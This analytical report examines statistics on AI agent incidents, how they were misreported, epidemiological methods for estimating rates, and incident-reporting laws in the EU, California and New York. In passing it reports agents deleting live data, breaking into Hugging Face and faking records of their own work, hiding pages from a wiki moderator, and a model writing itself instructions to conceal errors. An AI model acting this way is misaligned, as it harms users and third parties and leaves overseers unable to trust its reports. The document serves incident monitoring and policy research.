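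According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026, while the Observatory recorded about twice that number in July alone. The two use different standards of evidence, so the difference doesn't mean that the database missed 150 equally well-supported cases.

### The count for July 2026

The OECD's monitor logged the July total of more than 300 cases as a single incident. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented that total as a record. The most exact figures come from an unsigned digest, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which gives 306 cases in July, an increase of 93.67% on June, and a running total of 1,664. An anonymous digest is a poor source, but its numbers are consistent. A rise of 93.67% to 306 implies 158 cases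 in June, the only whole number that gives that percentage.

The study had found 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March, more than the 306 in July. July could still be a record for a calendar month, because the study's final period lasted 32 days and ran across two months. The two periods had almost the same number of incidents per day.

If the running total goes back to October 2025 and stops at the end of July, subtraction also gives a figure for the spring.

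| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| 13 March to 31 May 2026 (by subtraction) | 502 | 6.3 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

The count fell after the study ended, according to these figures, and returned to its late-winter level in July. Eastern Eye reports that the total of more than 1,600 covers only 2026. If so, the spring figure would be at least 7 a day, but the count would still have fallen by June. Either way, the growth of 47% a month did not continue, since there would then have been nearly 2,000 cases in July.

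Neither this nor the earlier rise shows whether agents were getting worse. Users may have tired of posting about deleted files once such stories were familiar. The jump in July may be partly due to news of the Hugging Face breach, which broke in the middle of that month and could have led people to check their own agents more closely or feel that their screenshots were worth sharing.

The comparison also depends on whether the Observatory changed its method. Its definition seems to be the same, since Eastern Eye describes a case in nearly the study's own words, as one with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. The source is still X. It is less clear whether the Observatory kept the same scoring model and search terms. Because so many incidents scored exactly at the threshold, a new model could change the count noticeably. A change in search terms would matter less, because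 the general term "AI" catches many posts about products that aren't on the list.

### What the headlines did with it

In March the Centre announced a "4.9x" increase in credible scheming-related incidents, in a text reproduced in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*. It compared this with the slower growth in online discussion and linked the timing to the release of more capable agents. Incidents counted as "credible" if they scored at least 5, which can include posts with some doubts about their credibility.

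The press then treated a rise in reports as a rise in misbehaviour. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the *Guardian* as writing that the study "charted a five-fold rise in misbehavior". The fivefold rise was in the number of incidents that people posted and a model accepted. The study's wording encourages the press's reading, because the abstract describes an increase in "real-world incidents" and the warnings about changes in use and reporting come much later.

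Cases also changed as they were retold. The Greek outlet LiFO reported that the agent in the Shambaugh case had attacked its own user for blocking it. Shambaugh was a stranger to the agent's owner, so the error presented an agent's harassment of an outsider as a rebellion against its user.

Coverage in August was more careful in places. Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026) said the number of incidents would "make you sweat", but it also explained that the Observatory depends on posts on X and probably misses many cases. It then described the Hugging Face breach and a government cybersecurity test alongside the July count, which could lead readers to think the 300 cases were similar, although many were probably closer to the gym class example.

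The most misleading headline came from the small site Tech Jack Solutions, which claimed that the rate at which agents ignore instructions had risen fivefold in six months. Calculating a rate requires knowing the number of interactions in which an agent could have ignored its instructions, and the researchers state that their method can't provide that number.

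## How to estimate rates and trends from incomplete records

A list of incidents alone isn't enough to calculate how often agents misbehave. Researchers have recently adapted several methods from epidemiology to learn more from incomplete records of AI incidents. These methods give fairly good estimates for self-driving cars, but for agents they mostly show which numbers somebody would have to publish before such estimates are possible.

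### From a question to a trend

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, usually consecutive years, and ask whether harm is growing faster or slower than use.

The analyst starts by writing a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have on US public roads per calendar year. "Are AI incidents increasing?" is too vague to answer, because two analysts could count different events among different systems and both be right.

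Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for each period. The US road safety regulator recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The analyst then grades the evidence for each estimate:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports that companies have to file.
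2. An estimate built from several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts, if the data can't support even a rough estimate.
4. No estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts can't agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two grades determines the confidence in the result. The crash count is in the first tier and the mileage in the second, so the result for cars gets medium confidence. Including abstention as a formal outcome is a good idea because it stops analysts from treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened.

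Finally, the two trends determine a label:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

Self-driving cars are classed as "mitigating" even though the number of crashes nearly doubled, because the label refers to a fall in risk per mile. It does not mean that fewer people were hurt.

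The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 around an estimate of 100 means a 95% range from 50 to 200. Software draws random values from these ranges many times and calculates a weight for each label. "Unclassifiable" gets weight when a trend is nearly flat or its direction is unclear. For cars, "mitigating" gets 91% of the weight. These percentages look more precise than they are, because the analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement.

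### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The goal is to estimate the number of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first looked for a minimum in the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to pick out the matching entries and estimate how many harms each described. This produced two entries in 2024, with one harm each, and 12 in 2025, totaling an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

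Nearly all of this increase came from two of the 12 entries, both composite reports, which cover many cases at once. Of the other ten, six were about individual people, three described safety tests, and one was another composite report. One of the two that accounted for most of the increase was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure counts people in distress, not cases where a chatbot failed them, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm.

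The OECD's monitor had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed composite reports and duplicates, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

The researchers regard the database figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate. That seems generous, because their own procedure abstains if either period has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had only two. Fortunately, the final classification hardly depends on these figures. The method uses them only as a floor, and even 110,025 is far below the main estimate for 2025, which the researchers built in three steps:

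1. They estimated how many people in the US used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic. The estimate grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent. This gave the exposure.
3. They multiplied the exposure by the share of bad responses. Based on OpenAI's tests of its models, they put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

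| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence and a weight of 58.6%. "Unclassifiable" gets 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the share of bad responses falls in roughly 82% of the random draws and rises in roughly 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, which is why "unclassifiable" gets so much weight.

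The calculation depends heavily on data from one company, OpenAI. The researchers applied a single figure from October 2025, the 0.15%, to both years, so their exposure trend reflects only the growth in users. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations. The estimate is too optimistic if other companies' chatbots, which made up a growing share of use over the period, did not improve in the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion chatbots.

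The method is more convincing because it allows researchers to abstain. Mengesha and colleagues classified two of the five questions they worked through and abstained on three: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. For the cyberattacks, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

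### A monitoring question for agents

A question about agents could be, "In how many runs per calendar year does a commercial coding agent that can change a live database delete or overwrite data without its operator's authorisation?"

| Quantity, for 2025 and 2026 | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an agent destroyed data | A few documented cases, such as Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026 | Cases that companies noticed and kept to themselves, and cases nobody noticed |
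| Runs in which an agent could change a live database | Only rough signs of growth, such as companies' spending on AI models | The number of agent runs, and the share with this kind of access |

Today's public evidence doesn't support an estimate of how often AI agents cause harm. Documented cases give a minimum for harm, but there is no usable figure for exposure, meaning how much agents are used where they could cause harm. Spending on AI models is a poor measure of exposure because it also covers chatbots, translation and many other uses, and a company can double its spending without giving any agent access to a live database. Rates from system cards can't fill the gap either, because they come from tests that are often designed to provoke bad behaviour.

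Outsiders can't analyse incident records that stay inside the companies, as Ezell and colleagues point out. Developers could let outsiders estimate a rate by publishing the number of runs with such access and what they found in a random sample of them, without releasing the records themselves. The sample would have to be large, because if one run in 100,000 goes wrong, a reviewer has to check about a million runs to expect ten cases. Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, so a search on this scale is possible.

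### When bias cancels out

A trend can be right even if the record misses nearly every incident, as long as the probability that an incident is recorded stays the same, because it then cancels out of the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than totals, provided the method of measurement does not change.

In 2026, OpenAI went from occasional disclosures to a framework with deadlines, and volunteers began searching the web for traces of agents. The invented figures below show how such changes can affect estimates of rates and trends.

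| | First period | Second period, same disclosure | Second period, more disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Inclusion probability | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Recorded incidents per million runs | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Incidents per run fell by 25% in both versions of the second period. With unchanged disclosure, the recorded rate also falls by 25%, even though the record misses 98% of incidents. With better disclosure, the record is three times as complete, so the recorded rate more than doubles, and an analyst would label the trend "escalating" when it is really "mitigating".

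An analyst who doesn't know how much disclosure changed can still calculate how large a change would explain the result on its own. Here the recorded rate rose by a factor of 2.25, so agents got worse only if incidents became less than 2.25 times as likely to be recorded. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a more formal version of this method, which gives a range for the true difference in harm rates instead of a single figure. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

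*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents involving advanced AI with an index of its use, both starting in 2023. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, computation and companies' spending. By 2025, the incident index had grown 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 variants that left out one or two of the data series.

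The true rate could have stayed the same only if incidents had become about five times less likely to enter the index. That would be a large drop, but it is possible, since the contributors suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing. Leaving out one series at a time can't rule out such a drop if several series have the same bias.

The estimated decline also depends heavily on the choice of series. Public incidents relative to companies' spending fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation figures relative to ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5% in one year, in the one comparison that uses a single company's data for both parts of the ratio. The contributors call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", which is fair. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and most of the data concern chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about agents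 in particular.

The share of incidents that get recorded can also change even if reporting habits stay the same. In the earlier example, severe incidents had a 0.8 probability of entering the record and minor ones 0.01, so 10 severe and 990 minor incidents left about 18 records. If the next year has 20 severe and 980 minor incidents, they would leave about 26. The recorded count would rise by 44%, although the total number of incidents is still 1,000. Counting severe and minor incidents separately avoids this problem.

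### Correcting for late reports

The latest months of a record show too few cases until late reports arrive. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. They use older cases to estimate how long reports usually take to arrive, then scale up the recent counts to account for reports still to come.

Suppose agents cause 20 incidents a month that will eventually become public. Half become public in the month they happen, 30% in the next month and 20% in the month after that. At the end of June, the record looks like this:

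| Month of the incident | Public by the end of June | Share expected to be public by then | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| May | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| June | 10 | 50% | 20 |

Without the correction, incidents seem to have halved since April. The correction accounts for incidents that will become public later, but not for those that never will.

Counting incidents by publication date avoids the false decline but creates a false surge when a company publishes a backlog. If a company publishes 30 old incidents in September, that month's count rises from 20 to 50.

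Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to entries in the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. The delay curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports account for much of the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. A correction based on one kind of incident can therefore be badly wrong for another.

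Reporting delays for agent incidents are probably closer to the long end of the range. If half of agent incidents take longer than 70 days to become public, as in Manifold's ledger, a record will include less than half of the incidents from its latest two months.

The correction assumes that incidents become public as quickly as they did in the past. Suppose 20 incidents occur every month, and new deadlines raise the share of July's incidents that become public in July from 50% to 80%. The record then contains 16 incidents for July, and an analyst who still divides by 50% gets 32, a 60% increase when the actual number hasn't changed.

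Many records also lack the dates that the method requires. *Whose Risks Count?* established when the harm began for 1,036 of its 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, it had only the date a database gave the incident, which may be the date of a news story.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of incidents:

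estimated total = size of list one × size of list two / overlap

Suppose one list contains 60 incidents, another contains 30, and 15 are on both. The first list includes half of the incidents on the second, which suggests that it includes about half of all incidents. If 60 is about half, the total is about 120. The two lists together contain 75 different incidents, so about 45 are missing from both.

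This requires four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Someone can tell reliably when two entries describe the same incident. If an editor overlooks five of the 15 matches, the estimate rises to 180.
- Being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- Incidents don't differ much in how likely they are to be listed.

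Even if all four hold, the numbers are small enough for chance alone to leave a 95% range of roughly 85 to 150.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet for AI incidents, because databases draw on the same news stories. Suppose there are 120 incidents, but the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, so 25 incidents are on both lists instead of 15. The estimate is then 60 × 30 / 25, or 72, which is 48 too low. The more sources the lists share, the more complete they appear. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an estimate from those two would very likely be too low.

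The fourth assumption can cause an even larger error. If two editors independently compile lists from the same 10 severe and 990 minor incidents, each list contains about 18 incidents, and about 6.5 are on both, nearly all of them severe. The formula gives a total of about 49, which is roughly the number of incidents that journalists find interesting, when the real total is 1,000.

Wang and colleagues searched for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 16 in the AI Incident Database and 20 in AIAAIC, with six in both. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 53, compared with the 30 that appear in at least one database. The databases share news sources, which biases the estimate downward. But the search relied on titles, and an incident with "agent" in one database's title may have "chatbot" in the other's, which hides some matches and biases the estimate upward. With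 only six matches, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 30 to 70. The result suggests that the two databases miss some publicly reported cases, but 53 is not a reliable estimate of how many agent incidents there have been.

Larger collections don't necessarily help. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Those figures exclude duplicates, so they can't be used in the formula, which depends on the overlap between databases. Researchers who merge databases could make the method much easier to use by publishing the number of duplicates they removed.

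Two public lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on either, such as those a company keeps secret.

### Tests against better records

Researchers in other fields have checked incomplete public records against better ones. Their results give some idea of how bad a record can be and still be useful.

Myers and Caniglia found that two leading newspapers covered fewer than half of the civil disorders on a list that itself came from newspapers, so the true share was probably lower. The media also favour demonstrations about subjects that already interest them, as they did in Washington, so coverage of a subject can rise and fall without any change in the number of protests. News about agents after the Hugging Face breach could easily have followed the same pattern.

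The comparison with AI fails because protests happen in public and their organisers usually want publicity, whereas an agent incident often happens on a private server, where the only witness may be a company that wants to avoid it. If newspapers miss half of all riots, they presumably miss a much larger share of agent incidents.

Reports of drug side effects are closer to reports of agent incidents, because they also depend on someone noticing a problem, suspecting the cause and bothering to report it. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this reporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Victims of fraud seem equally reluctant to report it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, that found only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau,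 an American consumer organisation.

Drug regulators still find the reports useful, partly because they can compare them with each other. If 30 of 100 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 50 of 500 reports about all other drugs, liver damage is three times as common among the first drug's reports, which is a good reason to investigate. An analyst could similarly check whether deleted files make up an unusually large share of the complaints about one AI agent product. This comparison doesn't require usage figures, and it still works if people report every kind of problem with that product more often. It fails if a famous case leads users to report deleted files in particular.

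But drug regulators have two advantages. They can estimate exposure from prescription figures, and a drug's chemical composition stays the same from year to year. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, and each customer gives the agent different tools and permissions. The version that caused a problem may no longer be in use by the time enough reports have arrived to reveal it.

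Self-driving cars provide the most direct test of an AI incident database, because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Allowing for late news reports raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

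The state's records and the database differed most clearly in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero in the state's records, while incidents in the database rose because journalists were writing so much about the company. Anyone who followed only the database would have thought the danger was growing when Cruise had just taken its cars off the road.

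The test is somewhat unfair to the database, which includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Those could never appear in a list of Californian collisions, so some of the mismatch comes from different definitions. The paper also describes the period as 85 months, although its dates span only 74. With so few incidents a month, even a good record would follow the state's figures only loosely. Fixing these problems would probably not improve the match much, though, because so few collisions make the news.

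Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't recover the real trend from the database alone, but that experts can still learn something by reading the reports in it. The researchers could identify from the reports when Waymo's cars first appeared in California, when Cruise's expansion increased the number of self-driving cars there, and when Cruise withdrew. They had already seen the state's records, so this was not a blind test. It also worked because a robotaxi company's arrival in a city makes the news, whereas usually nobody outside a bank finds out when it gives a coding agent access to its live database.

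## What mandatory reporting adds to the public record

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could check the AI Incident Database against official records. The European Union and California also require developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. But these requirements cover far fewer events, and officials don't have to publish the individual reports, so they could learn a good deal about agent incidents without adding much to the public record.

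### Who must report, and what

Article 55, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". EU law presumes this risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold that is under review, according to the European Commission. These companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

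Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices, to report incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them 15 days from becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before then.

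Both articles use the term "serious incident". Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Some of these thresholds are lower than they sound. For example, Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance counts a temporary impairment of a bodily function as serious harm to health. But the European Commission (2025) wrote that guidance for Article 73 only, so developers of general-purpose models can't assume it applies to them.

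California's law applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
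- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

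The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Senate bill *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York |
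| Who receives it | AI Office | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from awareness | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Urgent deadline | None in the article | 2 or 10 days | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
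| Yearly summary | None required | None required | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

A report to California needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 doesn't require the model version, the system prompt or a log, which are the details Manifold found missing from most public disclosures. New York's new office can make rules requiring developers to report or publish more after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

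As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires AI services to report illegal content to the government, but it has more to do with censorship than with agents. The closest US federal equivalent is the voluntary guidance on control incidents that three agencies published in October 2026.

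Federal guidance could still become binding through state law. California and New York can each accept a federal standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and a developer that chooses the federal standard breaks state law if it fails to comply. New York would still get a copy of every report, but California might not, so California's yearly count of reports could fall because developers had switched to reporting to the federal government.

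### Three kinds of incident under these laws

The table shows how the laws would probably apply to three kinds of agent behaviour seen in 2026. New York's law was not yet in force, so its column shows how it would apply to similar cases from 2027 onward.

| Case | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes to an outside website without causing harm | Probably no report | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
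| An agent enters a third party's system | Report if one of the four serious outcomes follows | Same, but only for high-risk systems | Report if there is injury, catastrophic damage or dangerous deception of the developer | As in California |
| A model hides its mistakes during training | Probably no report | No report | Report only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California |
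| What the public would see | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish | At most, part of an anonymised total | At most, part of an anonymised total |

DseWiki is an example of the first kind. The agents spammed a dormant wiki, which is a nuisance rather than serious harm to property. They also hid pages, but from the wiki's moderator rather than their developer, so California's fourth category doesn't fit well either. OpenAI nevertheless sent the European Commission a report, perhaps because it read its duty broadly or decided to be cautious. The public still doesn't know what the report contains.

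The EU definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that an agent still in training falls outside Article 55. The Commission might well disagree, especially if the agent had already damaged someone's property.

The breach of Hugging Face is a harder case. EU data protection rules protect a fundamental right, so the theft of Europeans' personal data could make such a breach a serious incident. In California, the break-in itself would probably not count, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. But the agents also faked some of the records of their own work, and that might count. The test they were taking was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would then have had to report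 the incident because of the deception, not the break-in.

If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so California's law would not have led to earlier disclosure. New York's wording could have made more difference. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before its leaders understood them.

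None of these provisions requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, so they would not have sped up OpenAI's late notice about the Medicare portal. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may set a deadline for such notice.

Hidden mistakes fit the wording of California's fourth category well. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to conceal errors, which looks like deceiving a developer to avoid being monitored. But inventing historical data is weak evidence of a greater risk of 50 deaths, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it showed such a risk.

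### What a yearly total can tell outsiders

California's Office of Emergency Services will send its yearly report to the Legislature and the governor. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report, although a document sent to the whole Legislature is unlikely to stay secret. The individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and New York's are exempt from that state's equivalent. In the EU, Article 55 reports are confidential, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the reports from the two articles or share them with the public.

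If California's first report contains no incidents, this will mean only that developers reported none. It won't show that agents behaved well, because most of what agents did in 2026 would not have qualified as reportable. A small total would also be hard to combine with other records. California's and New York's figures are both anonymised, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the same incident appeared in both.

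These reports would be much more useful if they included the number of incidents that had already become public by other means. If the office reviewed 12 incidents and 3 had already appeared in the news or in a company's blog post, outsiders would know that about a quarter of the reported incidents of this kind had become public. Researchers almost never have such a figure for agents, and the office could publish it without naming a company. The figure would cover only severe incidents that developers had found and reported, and with 12 incidents it would be imprecise.

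### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining three kinds of reporting. Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, people and groups may report other incidents and get clear guidelines for doing so. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdogs, as in the AI Incident Database.

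Dixon and Frase argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each miss something. Mandatory reporting covers only what the law defines. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Citizens can report only what they see. Dixon and Frase therefore want one central authority to set minimum requirements, including a standard classification, which other agencies could adapt to their own fields. They also propose an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as such boards do in transport, and the automatic collection of technical data. Automatic collection is well suited to agents, since they already leave digital logs.

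California has adopted a small version of the hybrid. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the state encourages them to report incidents with less powerful models. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the office must review only those from developers and may ignore the rest. If researchers had reported DseWiki there, the office would not have had to review their evidence.

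Neither state has created an investigation board. Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system but must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That rule is worth copying because an AI company can retrain or withdraw a model within days, which may leave outside investigators with nothing to examine.

Wei and Heim similarly argue for having many sources, based on nine safety-critical industries. Eight of the nine have reporting systems besides independent databases. Evidence about agents is scattered much as it is for pesticide incidents, which reach the authorities through farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government departments because the harm can appear far from where someone used the product.

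### What aviation trades for candour

An incident reporting system can be designed to help an industry learn or to hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely do both, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, divides its voluntary reporting into at least eight programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

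NASA runs aviation's best-known confidential reporting system and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA, which does, usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it promptly. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports and then publishes many of them, so the public can read what happened without learning who made the mistake.

The new AI laws keep the text of a report from the public but allow officials to share it with other parts of government. New York's office must consider sending it to the state's attorney general, who can sue the developer. Companies therefore have little protection from punishment, and the public doesn't learn which company was involved or what happened.

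The aviation model would not transfer perfectly to AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name hides who wrote the report. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone reading an anonymous report about agents hiding pages from a German wiki's moderator would have guessed the developer once the case was in the news. A confidential system would work better for the many businesses that use agents. A software company could describe how a coding agent deleted its backups, and readers could learn from the mistake without knowing which company it was.

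### Protection for staff and outside audit

Reporters learned of OpenAI's internal arguments about DseWiki from people who spoke anonymously. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. These protections don't cover telling a journalist.

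Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each case. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule is strong but covers few people. An engineer who notices a misbehaving agent while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

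Protected reports add little directly to the public record because they are also exempt from public access. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised yearly summary of them. Their main effect may be inside companies, where a manager who wants to leave an incident unreported has to consider who else knows and might report it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's lawmakers considered similar protection and a requirement for third-party audits, but the final act includes neither.

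An audit could find incidents that a company had missed or decided not to count. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks and reports 5 incidents. An auditor checks a random 100,000 of those tasks and finds 4 that qualify, which suggests about 40 in total. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range is roughly 11 to 102, and even the low end is more than twice the number reported.

Large developers in both states must publish how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer can comply by stating that none did. If evaluators such as METR had a legal right of access, they would no longer have to wait for developers to invite them.

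### Objections to compulsory reports

Companies may reasonably object to instant publication of compulsory reports because it could make early mistakes public. Hugging Face first blamed an unknown attacker, and a regulator's website could have spread that error further. The objection has little force against confidential reports to officials. Article 73 lets providers file an incomplete report first, and both states let developers amend theirs. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

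The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That may be true for weeks or months, but it doesn't explain why a report should still be exempt from disclosure years after the developer has fixed the problem.

Others object that the definitions are too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues think the EU's excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and the American ones exclude far more. A narrow definition lets companies tell when they must report, and lawmakers can widen it later. But the annual review that SB 53 requires does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". A state department must recommend only whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

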